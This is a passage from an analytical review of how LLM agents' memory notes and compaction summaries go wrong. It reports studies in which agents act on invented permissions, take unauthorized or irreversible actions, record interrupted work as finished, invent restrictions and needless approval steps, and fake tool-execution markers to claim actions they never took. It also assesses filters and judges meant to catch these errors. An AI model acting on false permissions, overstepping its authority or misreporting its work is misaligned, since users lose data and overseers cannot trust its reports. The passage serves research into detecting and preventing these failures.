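Some evidence suggests that standing rules did more harm, at least for Sonnet 4.6. When its memory file already contained a long profile of the user's hobbies, fewer of its notes stated a standing rule, and its average rate of unsafe actions fell from 80 to 53 per cent. The notes that still stated a rule were about as harmful as before. Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 showed no comparable, consistent improvement. GPT-5.6 wrote standing rules in only 15 per cent of its permission notes, a far smaller share than the Claude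 models did, but its notes still made it act unsafely more often.

Liang and colleagues suggest that a note about a permission should record the task, the occasion and who gave the permission. A note about a refusal needs nearly the same details. They also suggest that the harness ask the user before the agent takes an irreversible action based on a remembered preference. This safeguard seems more dependable, because it would still work when the agent reads too much into an accurate note. However, their scenarios were built to provoke the problem, so the percentages don't indicate how often it occurs in ordinary use.

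### Refusals that outlive their reason

Keeping every refusal can also cause harm. If the owner approves the designer's request on Wednesday and the agent's memory still reads "do not send the customer file", the newsletter is delayed for no reason. Resumed sessions carry a similar risk. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* describes a session resumed a week later as "the old conversation in a new environment". In that week, someone may have repaired the broken email tool that made the agent decline.

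Recorded refusals are one possible cause of the 14.3-point loss of legitimate work in EAL-BENCH. The loss was largest in cybersecurity, where the executors also refused or escalated most often, at 51 per cent of requests against 42 in purchasing and 30 in trading. After three rounds, the cybersecurity memories held an average of 4.4 genuine, active permissions, compared with 5.8 in the control. The writers may have treated a logged refusal as a sign that the permission behind the request had lapsed, but Cerruti and colleagues did not trace which log lines led writers to remove permissions.

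Preventing false permissions did not reverse the loss of legitimate actions. When the researchers told the writers to record only permissions that an authorized approver had granted, the number of permissions based solely on the agent's own log fell by 91 per cent, but the rate of legitimate actions stayed within a few points of what it had been without the instruction.

Memory can also make agents too critical. Liang and colleagues also had users describe how uncritical feedback had hurt them, and the agents took notes. With those notes, Opus 4.7 claimed to find flaws in 60 per cent of sound arguments, up from about 1 per cent. As with refusals, the agents applied a reasonable request in situations where it didn't fit.

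Cerruti and colleagues tested a blunt safeguard that deleted every stored permission citing anyone without the power to grant it. The rate of unauthorized actions fell from 23.5 to 7.3 per cent, but the rate of legitimate actions fell from 93.1 to 53.2 per cent, because many valid permissions also cited a colleague who lacked that power.

Having the writer rebuild its memory from the full history every three blocks worked better. The unauthorized rate fell from 27.7 to 4.3 per cent and the legitimate rate rose slightly, though the writer had to read up to three times as much text. The benefit depended heavily on when the rebuild happened. In one purchasing test, the executors carried out 2.5 per cent of unauthorized requests when the rebuild followed the last misleading messages, but 48.1 per cent when two ordinary updates came after it. For a refusal, a harness that stores the transcript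 could have the agent look up the original exchange just before it acts, which would avoid the timing problem and require much less reading than rebuilding the whole memory.

An outdated or invented permission is more serious than an outdated refusal, because it can lead the agent to send out customer data that nobody can call back. An outdated refusal usually leads to just one question to the owner, provided the record states the reason. An agent that reads "Declined because the owner had not approved" knows whom to ask, but one that reads only "do not send the file" has nothing to check. For irreversible actions, the agent should therefore lean towards the refusal and ask. But an agent that keeps raising settled refusals gives its user a reason to tell it to stop asking. The broad notes in *The Memory Trap* began similarly, with users who had grown tired of confirming minor chores.

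## Interrupted commands recorded as confirmed results

In EAL-BENCH, writer models turned log lines about refused or escalated orders into permissions. Compactors can make a similar error about the agent's own work by recording a command that never finished as successful. *Compaction as Epistemic Failure* (Tamba, 2026) describes this failure in Claude Code, where later sessions inherited the false results without checking them.

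### From the terminal to the next session

While a script runs, it prints progress lines to the terminal, and the harness passes them to the model as tool output. These lines don't prove that the script has saved anything, because many scripts write their results to a file or database only at the end.

Suppose the bookshop agent has moved 2,700 of the 3,000 stock records and runs a script to move the last 300 in six batches of 50. The script prints "moved 50 records" after each batch, but the database saves the changes only when a final step confirms them all. After four batches, the harness kills the script for reaching its time limit. The script's exit code, a number that indicates how a program ended, is 143, which conventionally means that the program received a signal to terminate. A program that finishes normally returns 0. The database discards the unconfirmed changes and still holds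 2,700 records.

The trajectory now contains four lines that look like success and one number that shows the interruption. If compaction happens at this point, the compactor may write "2,900 of 3,000 records moved, 100 to go". The next session starts at record 2,901, moves the last 100 and reports the job as finished. The database is still missing 200 records, but nothing in the model's input indicates this.

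Daniel Vaughan recounts one of Tamba's cases in a blog post. The summary listed two iterations, A1 and A2, as completed, but the output file contained no successful entries and eleven HTTP 400 errors, which a server returns when it rejects a request as invalid. A session running Claude Opus 4.6 inherited the false confirmation from an earlier session running Claude Opus 4.7.

Tamba attributes the failure to treating text seen in the terminal as if it had been saved to durable storage. The eleven errors slightly complicate this explanation because they suggest that the server had rejected requests, which is a different problem from losing good results when a command is killed.

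The terminal did show the lines, so the results are closer to distortions, although Tamba's title calls them fabricated. An automatic check that only looks for a source for each statement could therefore accept "A1 and A2 completed". To catch the error, it would also have to consider the exit code or open the output file.

### Four cases in 48 hours

According to Vaughan, Tamba documented four instances from a single 48-hour workflow and made no claim about how common they are. Estimating a rate would require knowing how many commands the harness killed in those two days and how many of those the summaries recorded correctly. All four cases also come from one author and one product, so something particular to that setup, such as a script that prints a success message too early, may have contributed. Vaughan's post is a guide to protecting OpenAI's Codex, but it gives no example of the failure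 in Codex.

The cases show that the error can happen and can pass from one session and model version to another. The error requires both an interrupted command and a compaction. *TraceLab* (2026), a study of coding-agent workloads, found at least one compaction in only 4.5 per cent of 2,676 Claude sessions and 18.4 per cent of 1,589 Codex sessions. Long batch jobs are probably more at risk than the average session.

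A timed-out command may still take effect, so a compactor also can't assume that it did nothing. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) notes that some harnesses kill a command at its time limit, while others move it to the background. In one mode of the harness built for that study, a command with a three-second limit was reported as timed out but kept running and completed its side effect, so a summary that recorded "timed out, no changes made" would have been false.

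### Omission, false success and a missing cause

A compactor can misrecord the interrupted script by omitting it, reporting the failure as a success, or recording the failure without its cause. Each error affects the next session differently.

| Summary | Likely next step |
|---|---|
| "2,700 of 3,000 records moved." | Run the same script and reach the same time limit |
| "2,900 of 3,000 records moved." | Start at record 2,901 and leave 200 records behind |
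| "2,700 of 3,000 records moved. The script failed on the rest." | Look for faults in the records, or try the same script again |

The omission leaves the count correct, and the agent loses only some time. The false success damages the result because the agent has no reason to return to the missing records. Without the cause, the agent knows there is a problem but lacks the information to choose a different approach.

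*LongPuzzleBench* (2026) describes agents that failed a puzzle about unscrewing bolts because they ran out of free holes for the bolts. After restarting, some wrote a structured account of what had gone wrong and what to try next. In all 24 accounts, they blamed problems such as unconfirmed moves or missing screenshots and did not identify the lack of free holes. They never proposed a different plan, and in 15 accounts they advised continuing or retesting the failed one. Some of the agents may never have known the cause, since their histories often ended before the final dead end, but earlier frames in several histories showed the holes filling up.

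Recording the wrong cause can be as harmful as recording none. In an example from *CaliMem* (2026), an agent searching for a better data-analysis method correctly recorded that rebalancing the data had lowered its score. It then concluded that rebalancing was generally ineffective and stopped considering it, although other settings might have worked. If the agent had recorded only that rebalancing lowered the score in that trial, it would have kept the evidence without ruling out those settings.

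### What a false success costs

Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, tested false reports of success directly in AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday apps. They stopped an agent just after it had changed an app's database, then varied whether the database still contained the change and whether the message about it in the agent's history reported success or failure. GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 continued from there, in 1,040 runs across 65 types of task. The table gives the share of runs in which the model completed the whole task.

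| | History reports success | History reports failure |
|---|---|---|
| Change missing from the database | 28% | 45% |
| Change present in the database | 49% | 38% |

The 28 per cent result corresponds to a script that was interrupted but that the summary lists as done. Accurately reporting the failure improved the result by 17 percentage points. The models repeated the original request in 53 per cent of runs when the change was missing, compared with 10 per cent when it was there, so they did not simply trust the success message, but they still finished far fewer tasks.

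A false report of failure, as with the command that kept running in the background, lowered performance by 10 points. When the original change had added a row to the database, Claude Sonnet 5 added the same row again in 51 per cent of runs after a false failure message, compared with 4 per cent after a true success message. In the bookshop, the duplicate could be a second order to a supplier.

The failure message stated that no data had changed, while the success message was the app's ordinary confirmation, so the difference in detail may explain part of the effect. In six of eight models, the value of a success message clearly depended on the database by the study's stricter statistical standard. Pakhomov and colleagues changed one message in each history and did not test compaction summaries, where a false "done" would appear without the original output.

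### Failed attempts and repeated work

No published study appears to have counted how often failed attempts survive compaction. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) come closest in *CompAct-Bench*. They took 200 tasks that an agent had solved in all three runs and interrupted one of the runs partway through. One of twelve models then compressed the history to about a tenth of its length, and the agent continued from the summary with no more steps than the original run had needed. It solved 56.7 per cent of the tasks on average, and 68.5 per cent with summaries by Claude Opus 5, the best compactor. Some of the failures would probably have happened without compaction, because the step limit left little room for an unlucky choice.

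Chen and colleagues then compared the summaries with the histories in the failed runs. When a summary left out something critical, the agent repeated finished work 18 percentage points more often than in the other failed runs. Summaries that treated an open question as settled were more common among runs that ended too early (57 per cent) than among those that ran out of steps (46 per cent). These correlations come only from failed runs, so they don't show how often such errors occur in successful ones.

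When the coding agents started from the partly changed code with neither a history nor a summary, they still solved between 58 and 72 per cent of the tasks, depending on where the run had stopped. But the code doesn't show attempts that the agent undid, so Chen and colleagues list rejected alternatives among the things a summary has to include.

*T1* (2026), a paper on training agents to work in a terminal, reports that a mismatch between two length settings caused 98.3 per cent of the full summaries in one training campaign to fail. The software fell back on a short fragment of the history. Agents repeated completed work, and their average number of turns rose from 22 to 30. *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) found more blocked or failed actions after compression even when summaries worked. It compared continuations of the same AppWorld runs with and without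 compressing the latest steps. With compression, an average of 0.108 more of the agents' first actions were blocked or failed, or about one extra for every nine compactions.

Success rates can fail to reflect this extra work. In *What Does Context Compression Cost an Agent?* (2026), agents in some settings needed substantially more effort to recover dropped information but completed the same share of tasks. A nearly complete summary did not cause this increase in effort.

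Recording a failure doesn't always stop an agent from repeating it. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) describes a research agent whose instruction file read "100 epochs causes overfitting—do not re-test", a warning against making 100 passes through the training data. The agent tested that setting at least six times over several runs, each time reasoning that the circumstances had changed. In another system from the same paper, agents lost about five rounds of work to failures already in their records.

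### The case for leaving mistakes out

OpenAI's archived guide compares summaries to "clean rooms", in which the summarizer corrects or omits earlier mistakes so that they don't spread. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that models, including larger ones, made more mistakes after seeing their own earlier mistakes. It tested frontier models without an extended reasoning step, so the result may not apply equally to today's agents. In *Pigeonholing* (2026), seven open-weight models answered multiple-choice science questions after wrong answers had appeared in the conversation. More than 75 per cent of their wrong choices repeated one of those answers.

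Labelling an error as an error does not always stop it from harming a model's later answers. *Contextual Drag* (2026) gave models faulty draft solutions to a number puzzle. Even when gpt-oss-20b correctly judged a draft to be wrong, it did much worse than without one, though Nvidia's Nemotron models partly recovered in such cases. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) found that small models tend to repeat a call they have just seen fail, and traced the problem to the exact text of the failed call in the context. A compactor that copies failed commands word for word could therefore make the agent more likely to run them again.

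These findings support removing false content, such as a wrong value, a faulty draft or the text of a bad command. They give less reason to remove the record that an error occurred. Pakhomov and colleagues point out that the work on models repeating their own errors used histories with no environment behind them, so the mistakes had no effects outside the text. But the bookshop agent's two wrong prices stay in the database whatever the summary contains. The compactor can drop the incorrect figures and still write that two prices need correcting. Deleting all mention of a failure may not stop the model from repeating it, either. Pakhomov and colleagues describe an experiment with small models in which retrying from a history without the failed step produced the most repeats of the failed call and did not raise task success.

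Their second experiment tested whether a cleaned history helped when the mistake itself was still in place. The agent had to fill a grid, such as a weekly plan, by looking up the right value for each slot. The researchers took 319 runs in which it had entered a wrong value, left that value in the grid, and gave the next model one of four histories. They then counted how many of the next two or three slots that still needed work ended up correct.

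| History given to the next model | Slots correct at the end |
|---|---|
| Original, with the wrong entry visible | 50.1% |
| Original, plus a note with no useful information | 50.6% |
| Original, plus a note that names the error and gives the right value | 65.8% |
| Wrong entry rewritten as if the agent had entered the right value | 43.7% |

The rewritten history contained the right value but led to worse results than the untouched one. The next model may have treated that slot as finished, but this can't fully explain the loss, because most of it occurred in other slots. Pakhomov and colleagues have no explanation for the loss in those other slots.

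The benefit of the note is harder to apply to compaction, because the note came as a user's message, which models may take more seriously than their own records, and it gave a verified answer that a compactor usually won't have. In separate runs, a note that flagged the entry as wrong without giving the right value had no clear effect. None of the four histories deleted the error, as a "clean room" summary might, so the experiment is good evidence against recording a failure as a success but only indirect evidence against leaving it out.

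OpenAI's sample prompt is more careful than the "clean rooms" comparison suggests. It tells the model to list the steps tried, with their errors and codes, and to explain which tool calls failed and why. If later information has replaced an earlier statement, the model should mark the earlier statement "Superseded:" and omit the details unless they are critical. A summary that follows these instructions still records that something changed, even when it omits the outdated details.

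### A summary entry for the interrupted script

The harness can copy the command and exit code from its own log, leaving the model to write the rest. This matters because models can imitate markers meant to prevent false claims. TechNewsWorld describes a system that added markers for executed tools to the model's compressed memory. The model learned to produce similar markers and claimed to have completed actions it had not.

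Vaughan recommends a program that runs after every command and replaces the output with a warning if the exit code is 143 or 137 (another code for a killed process). This would stop many false successes before compaction, but it discards the progress lines, which show roughly how far the script got. An entry for the bookshop script can include those lines without presenting them as proof.

| Field | Entry |
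|---|---|
| Command | `move_records.py`, for records 2,701 to 3,000 |
| Exit status | 143. The harness sent a signal to stop the script at its ten-minute limit. |
| Last confirmed state | 2,700 records in the new database, counted before this run |
| Evidence from this run | The terminal showed four of six batches (200 records) as moved. The agent has not checked the database since. |
| Unverified | Whether the database kept any of the 200 records, and whether the script has really stopped |
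| Before continuing | Make sure the script is no longer running and count the records. Then move the missing ones in smaller runs. |

The agent that reads this entry counts the records, finds 2,700 and moves the remaining 300 in six runs. If the database had kept the four batches, the count would have been 2,900, and the agent would have moved only the last 100, without duplicating the 200 already saved.

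## Decisions without a source in OpenClaw summaries

The last row of the bookshop agent's entry is advice to the next agent to make sure the script has stopped and to count the records. No tool printed that advice, so the compactor must have inferred it. The advice is sound here, but if the compactor had misunderstood the job, its mistake would have appeared in the same list as the exit code, with nothing to mark it as an inference. In *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, Guanghui Min and Chen Chen measured how much of this reasoning OpenClaw's summaries contain, and then tried deleting it.

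### What the prompts ask for

In October 2026, Min and Chen collected 29 compaction prompts from the official repositories and documentation of agent systems. Of these, 21 ask for decisions or next steps, so most compactors have to reason about the history as well as record it. Seventeen ask for next steps or pending work. Eighteen ask for decisions, but only nine of those also ask for the reasons. The survey does not cover Claude Code or the server-side compaction in OpenAI's and Anthropic's APIs.

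*Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (2026) reproduces the Codex CLI prompt, which is fairly typical. It is an instruction to write a handoff summary for another model, including the key decisions made and "clear next steps". Codex then introduces the summary to the next model as an account of another model's "thinking process". This is a fair warning about the summary as a whole, but it doesn't distinguish lines that report a tool's output from lines that state conclusions.

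It makes sense for prompts to ask for plans, because a compactor that recorded only tool outputs would force the agent to plan again after every compaction. In *You don't need long context*, Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026) tested agents that take at most one action before each compaction, so the summary is the only place to keep a plan. The agents' performance on long software tasks did not collapse.

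### The audit

OpenClaw's default compaction mode for new installations requires five headings in each summary: decisions, open tasks, constraints and rules, pending user requests, and exact identifiers such as file paths and web addresses. Min and Chen tested it on tasks from AppWorld, the set of simulated apps, using GPT-5.6 Luna both as the agent and to write the summaries. They set the context limit at 4,096 tokens so that compaction would happen within each task.

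A model called Jev, which returns a probability instead of text, then scored each bullet point. It estimated the probability that the bullet point contained information from a tool output or the previous summary, rather than only plans, decisions or interpretations of the task. Bullet points that scored below 0.5 counted as unsupported. The audit covered 26,881 bullet points, and the unsupported share differed greatly between sections.

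| Section of the summary | Unsupported entries |
|---|---|
| Exact identifiers | 3.4% |
| Decisions | 21.0% |
| Open tasks | 67.7% |
| Pending user requests | 86.1% |

This order follows largely from the definition, which does not count the user's messages as a source. File paths usually come from a tool, while pending requests come from the user. OpenClaw also makes the user's task the first item under pending requests. The 86.1 per cent therefore probably reflects mostly accurate repetition of what the user asked for.

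The lack of a source is also weak evidence that an entry is wrong. For 300 entries from the decisions and open tasks, language-model annotators judged separately whether each had a source and whether it was correct, and the researchers settled the disagreements. Of the supported entries, 92.2 per cent were correct, against 90.6 per cent of the unsupported ones. The standard was lenient, since an entry counted as correct if following it would not violate any check in the task's evaluation, even if the step was pointless.

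The shares in the table are upper bounds, because Jev often fails to recognise a source. In the sample, it recognised only 64.2 per cent of the supported entries. The published figures allow a rough correction. Two entries had no clear verdict on correctness, and 24 of the other 298 were wrong. Combined with the two correctness rates, these counts imply about 245 supported entries and 53 unsupported ones, so about 18 per cent lacked a source. Based on Jev's labels, that share would be roughly 46 per cent. The correction doesn't give a new figure for each section, because the sample contained equal numbers of decisions and open tasks, and of entries from successful and failed runs. But it suggests that the audit reports more than twice the true share of unsupported reasoning.

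Counting earlier summaries as a source, however, lowers the share of unsupported entries. At the first compaction, 54.9 per cent of decisions and open tasks were unsupported. From the third onwards, the share was 29.6 per cent, partly because the previous summary can then count as a source. A task the compactor invented in the first summary may count as supported in the second.

Only 22.6 per cent of the supported decisions and open tasks were still in the next summary in nearly the same words, compared with 20.5 per cent of the unsupported ones. These figures don't measure loss, because finished tasks should disappear and a reworded decision would count as gone. Still, a refusal listed under decisions isn't guaranteed to appear there next time, particularly since OpenClaw prompts the compactor to rework the old summary and prune "stale" details.

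### Failed runs that followed the summary

Min and Chen also examined the 44 runs that failed, excluding nine from one task template whose reference solution confuses seconds with minutes. For each of the other 35, annotators found the action that caused the failure and checked whether it carried out an entry in the summary. It did in 29 runs. Tool outputs supported 4 of those entries, contradicted 3, and neither supported nor contradicted the other 22.

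In 15 of the 29 runs, the compactor had reworded one of the user's conditions. In one example, from a separate set of test tasks, the user asked the agent to copy the previous day's habit log, "except I did not meditate today". The log lists each habit with a yes or a no, so the agent should have set meditation to "no". The compactor recorded a decision to omit meditation. The agent deleted the line in its next action, and the task failed in two of three runs.

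This distorts the user's message. This setup keeps the task instruction word for word, so the agent still had the original request in its context, but it followed the summary's version. In the third run, the agent succeeded with the same entry in its summary, so the entry made the error more likely but did not guarantee it.

In five other runs, the compactor added something nobody had asked for. In one, the user wanted a refund for a payment, and the summary added that the agent should verify and report the resulting transaction. The agent finished by submitting a transaction number as its answer, although the task expected no answer. In three runs, the summary contradicted the record, for instance by misstating how much money was sent to a roommate.

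The 29 out of 35 figure is less damning than it sounds, because an agent is supposed to follow its summary after compaction, and many of its good actions probably carry out summary entries too. The tracing covered only failed runs, so there is no rate for successful ones. A single task template also accounts for nine of the 22 unsupported entries.

Min, Wu and colleagues (2026) made the missing comparison in a related experiment, reported in *Adapting Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents with Counterfactual Continuations*. They restored the state of AppWorld at 197 compactions and continued the run from each one to its end, nine times with the old context and nine times with the summary. At least one summary lowered the success rate in 12 of 15 failed runs and 22 of 67 successful runs. With only nine continuations on each side, some of these differences must be due to chance. Only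 11 of the 197 summaries cut the success rate by more than 50 percentage points, so a few bad summaries seem to account for most of the lost successes.

Unneeded tasks in a summary could also explain why agents fail to stop. *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* repeatedly sampled the agent's next action in runs that were about to end. With the full history, the agent ended the task in 66.6 per cent of samples. With an OpenClaw-style summary and a limit of about 2,000 tokens, it did so in 44.6 per cent, and more often kept working or added an unnecessary answer. The study doesn't separate invented tasks from other causes, such as a poor record of what was finished.

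### How Source-Judged Compaction works

Min and Chen propose a filter called Source-Judged Compaction, which runs after the compactor has written its summary and before the agent sees it. It first splits the summary into its bullet points. For each one, a keyword search picks the three most relevant passages from the tool outputs. Jev then receives these passages together with the task, the latest interaction, the previous summary and all the bullet points, and gives each entry $k$ a source score $p_k$ between 0 and 1. The filter keeps the entry if

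$$p_k \geq 0.5$$

and deletes it otherwise. It rewrites nothing, and what remains becomes both the agent's summary and a source for the next compaction. In the habit-log task, the decision to omit meditation scored 0.15. With that entry gone, the agent went back to the user's wording, set the habit to "no" and succeeded in all three runs.

The main results are the shares of tasks an agent solved in all three runs on AppWorld and on OfficeBench, a set of 95 office tasks. The last column shows a variant in which the compactor's own model replaced Jev as judge.

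| Benchmark and model | No filter | Jev as judge | Compactor as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, GPT-5.6 Luna | 64.3% | 73.2% | 75.6% |
| AppWorld, MiniMax-M3 | 55.4% | 62.5% | 50.0% |
| OfficeBench, GPT-5.6 Luna | 68.4% | 73.7% | 60.0% |
| OfficeBench, MiniMax-M3 | 74.7% | 76.8% | 70.5% |

With Jev, the gains range from 2.1 to 8.9 percentage points. The smallest gain amounts to two tasks, and average accuracy in that setting fell by one point. The filter removed 13 to 21 per cent of entries and cost less than a fifth of a cent per task.

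The compactor did badly as its own judge in three of the four settings. It deleted about as many entries as Jev, so shorter summaries alone can't explain Jev's gains. Its verdicts were also less consistent, changing on 8.6 per cent of entries when the researchers sent the same requests five times, compared with 2.1 per cent for Jev.

Deleting unsupported entries helps even though they are right about as often as supported ones, probably because deleting a correct entry did little harm on these benchmarks. Each task is a single instruction that stays in the agent's context, so deleting a wrong restatement stops the agent from following it, and the agent can still read the original if a correct one is deleted. In a long conversation, the compactor may replace the original too, leaving the agent nothing to consult if a restatement is deleted.

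### Deleting a false rule or stating the true one

*When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (Chu, 2026) supports this explanation with different tasks. Chu gave small open-weight models synthetic jobs with a ledger of what the models were allowed to do. After compaction, the agent saw only the system prompt and its summary, not the user's request. Chu looked for summaries that stated a restriction or an approval the record did not support, then reran the agent from the point of compaction with those sentences replaced by neutral filler.

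Unsupported statements about permission were rare. On new tasks in Chu's study, two AI readers confirmed an unsupported restriction in 1.2 per cent of summaries by Qwen3-8B and 2.4 per cent of those by gpt-oss-20b. They confirmed an unsupported approval in 0.1 per cent and 1.3 per cent, respectively. The true rates may be higher, because the readers saw only summaries that a rule-based program had flagged. The rates are far below those in the OpenClaw audit, mainly because Chu counted only wrong statements about permission, while the audit counted any entry without an approved source.

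Removing a false approval usually reduced unauthorized actions. In two sets of tests combined, they fell from 24 to 7 of 120 runs, and in a later set from 17 to 11 of 48. Chu decided to combine the first two sets only after seeing the results. All the improvement in those two sets came from gpt-oss-20b, on four types of task.

Removing a false restriction had much less effect. In the main test, agents asked for needless or misdirected approval in 126 of 148 runs with the original summary and in 119 after the researchers removed the restriction, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When the researchers instead replaced the restriction with the true permission, the number fell to 43.

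In one case, an agent sent a request to publish to "release notes for version 4.2", and the system rejected it because the target was wrong. The correct target, "release-notes", needed no approval, but the summary recorded the rejection as a need for approval. When that sentence was removed, the agent still lacked the correct target and asked for confirmation in all four runs. It never asked when the sentence was replaced with the correct permission.

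Deleting the incorrect entry worked in the habit-log task because the correct information was still in the context, but in the release-notes task it was not. A filter that can only delete entries will therefore help less as more of the original conversation is lost from the context.

Chu also traced where 64 of the false restrictions came from. In 46 cases, the agent's reasoning before compaction had linked the action with approval, often as a guess such as "Before publishing, I might need approval". The compactor turned such guesses into requirements. The system prompt had said vaguely that some actions need approval. Replacing that statement with one saying that only the rules or the user's request create such requirements cut the share of summaries with a false restriction from 1.8 to 0.3 per cent on new tasks. Agents still asked for the approvals they needed about as often as before.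 According to Chu, OpenAI has reported similar behaviour in its training runs, where an agent followed restrictions that its predecessor had invented.

### What a source filter does to refusals and promises

These traced cases are a good reason to exclude the agent's own words as a source, since a guess in the agent's reasoning isn't evidence that a rule exists. But the agent's own words are the only source for what it refused or promised. Suppose the compactor wrote a complete and accurate first summary for the bookshop agent, and Source-Judged Compaction then checked it.

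| Accurate entry | Where it comes from | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| A faulty script overwrote 40 prices, and the agent restored 38 | Tool outputs | Kept |
| The agent matches records by ISBN, because some titles exist in several editions | The agent's decision, based on stock records it read | Kept |
| Prices must not change | The owner's message | Deleted |
| The agent declined to copy card numbers | The agent's message | Deleted |
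| The agent will send the owner a list before it finishes | The agent's message | Deleted |

The filter would keep the mistake and delete the promise to report it. Nobody has run this test, and the results above are predictions based on the wording of Jev's question, which excludes entries that contain only plans, decisions or interpretations of the task. The filter might keep a promise that names the two wrongly priced books, because their titles came from the database. In the published tests, it kept 84 to 93 per cent of decisions, so most decisions apparently mention something a tool returned. Refusals are less likely to, because an agent that declines a request often calls no tool.

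The published tests include one harmful deletion of this kind. A compactor had correctly noted that a text message should go only to newly registered recipients, and the filter removed the note. GPT-5.6 Luna recovered the restriction from the task instruction, but MiniMax-M3 did not and failed in two of three runs.

Min and Chen acknowledge that in longer conversations, earlier user messages would have to count as a source, which would preserve the ban on changing prices. Wang and colleagues' constraint extractor would also preserve the ban, by storing it outside the summary, but neither change would preserve the refusal or the promise.

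*SpecCompact* (2026) describes a system that also checks a summary line by line, but with a broader rule. Its judge accepts a line if anything in the trajectory supports it, including the agent's own messages. The refusal and the promise would pass, and so might an agent's false claim to have restored all 40 prices. The judge's prompt includes an instruction to reject anything "promoted beyond what the trajectory confirms", so a guess about approval should fail if the judge identifies it as a guess.

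I think the source an entry needs should depend on what it claims. The database is the best evidence of whether the prices are right, but not of what the agent promised the owner, which is in its message to her. A filter could accept the agent's messages for refusals, promises and reasons, and require a tool output for anything about the state of the files or the database. "The agent told the owner that it had restored all 40 prices" would pass, while "all 40 prices are restored" would not. An entry about a permission would need a message from someone with the power to grant it.

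Labelling each entry with its source is an alternative to deleting it. *LMLineage* (2026) presents software that estimates how much of each sentence comes from the user, a tool or the model. It attributes one sentence from an OpenClaw session 72 per cent to the user's prompt and 28 per cent to the model. The developers have not finished measuring whether this helps agents complete tasks. A review of agent security, *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), cites stronger evidence from stored memories. In 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model, rewriting made a memory appear to carry more authority than its source. Storing a label for the source's authority eliminated the resulting unauthorized actions.

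### Checking a summary against the agent's next steps

Slipstream, a compaction system from May 2026, tests the summary against the agent's behaviour. Normally the agent stops while the compactor works. Slipstream lets it continue from the full history, so it has taken several more steps by the time the summary is ready. A judge model then compares the summary with those steps.

The judge gives two scores from 0 to 10. The plan score $P$ reflects whether the agent is pursuing what the summary lists as unfinished. The information score $I$ reflects whether the summary contains the facts that the agent's reasoning relies on. Slipstream accepts the summary if

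$$\text{round}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}P + \tfrac{1}{2}I\right) \geq 7.$$

If the judge accepts the summary, the agent continues from it, with its latest steps added word for word. If the judge rejects it, the system repairs the summary using the judge's diagnosis and the agent's recent steps. If the problem is too widespread to repair, the system compacts again in the ordinary way.

One of Slipstream's motivating examples is a summary that turns a limited edit into a global one. Each fact in such a summary can be accurate while the plan is wrong. An agent that still has the full history would keep making the limited edit, so the judge can detect the conflict. A filter that only checks for sources could easily miss it, because the files and functions in the entry all exist. But averaging the fact and plan scores is a weakness here, because a summary with perfect facts and a plan score of 4 gets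 exactly 7 and passes.

The developers tested Slipstream with Qwen3.5-9B and Seed-OSS-36B. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, agents using Slipstream solved 2.6 to 8.8 percentage points more tasks than those using ordinary compaction. The largest gains were with Qwen, for example from 22.0 to 30.8 per cent. On BrowseComp, which tests difficult web searches, the gains were 1.3 to 4.6 points. Runs also took 11 to 40 per cent less time, because the agent no longer waited for the compactor. When the developers still ran the compactor in parallel but accepted every summary, the time saving remained but the accuracy gain disappeared, so that gain appears to come from checking and repairing the summaries.

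The judge rejected only 5.4 to 8.5 per cent of summaries on SWE-bench Verified, but compaction happened often, so the share of runs with at least one rejection was probably larger. In a run with five compactions and a 7 per cent chance of rejection at each, the chance of at least one rejection is about 30 per cent ($1 - 0.93^5 \approx 0.30$). To account for the whole gain of almost nine points, repairs would have to turn nearly a third of those runs from failures into successes. That is possible if the rejected summaries were the rare, very harmful ones that Min and colleagues found.

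### What the two methods miss

Source-Judged Compaction examines where an entry came from, and Slipstream examines what the agent does next, so they fail on different errors. Both fail on some of those that matter most for an agent's account of itself.

| The summary… | Source-Judged Compaction | Slipstream |
|---|---|---|
| adds a next step nobody asked for | Deletes it, unless it mentions something a tool returned | Can object if the agent does something else |
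| counts 200 unsaved records as moved | Keeps the claim, because the terminal printed those lines | Accepts the claim if the agent made the same mistake |
| omits a fact the agent is about to use | Can't restore it | Can restore it |
| omits a refusal or promise that matters much later | Can't restore it | Usually accepts the summary |
| correctly records a refusal | May delete it | Leaves it in place |

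A filter that only deletes can improve a summary's precision but not its recall. Slipstream can improve recall, but only for information that comes up in the next few steps, because its judge has no access to the old history. While the bookshop agent is cleaning supplier addresses, none of its steps refer to card numbers or the promised list, so a summary that omits them could still score 10 on both counts.

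Waiting longer before checking would catch more but would require a longer context. Min and colleagues followed every continuation to the end of the task, which shows a summary's full effect on success but takes far too many runs for everyday use. Even then, a forgotten refusal would show up only if someone repeated the request before the task ended.

Slipstream also judges a summary against the agent's next steps, whether or not those steps are right. If an agent on ProgramBench started downloading the original source code while its history was being compacted, a summary that omitted the ban on internet use would match its behaviour. A summary that stated the ban would get no credit for doing so, and the judge is not instructed to look for broken rules.

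A check can find a missing refusal only if it runs while the old history is still available and looks specifically for refusals. According to *Inside the Scaffold*, Google's Gemini CLI was the only coding agent in the survey that checks its own compaction. After writing a summary, the model takes an extra turn to look for lost information. But this check is general, and a general question about missing information worked poorly on Fox and colleagues' clinical notes. A more specific check would have the agent list the requests it declined, the errors it has not yet repaired, the promises it made and its reasons for the current approach. This list could go into the summary before the harness removes the history.

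## Whether a summary can report the agent's reasoning

An agent could list its refusals and promises by copying them from its own messages, and anyone with the transcript could check the list. Its reasons are harder to check because the transcript contains at most what the model wrote about why it acted, which can differ from what determined the action.

Suppose the bookshop agent decides to move stock records in batches of 50, and an old sample script in the same folder also uses 50. When researchers change the script's batch size to 200 and rerun the agent from the same point, it usually chooses 200, so the script seems to determine the choice. But in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts, the agent writes "batches of 50 will keep each transaction small" and never mentions the script. The written reasoning therefore omits the apparent cause. If a later compaction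 summary states that the agent chose 50 "because larger batches time out", the summary also misreports the written reasoning.

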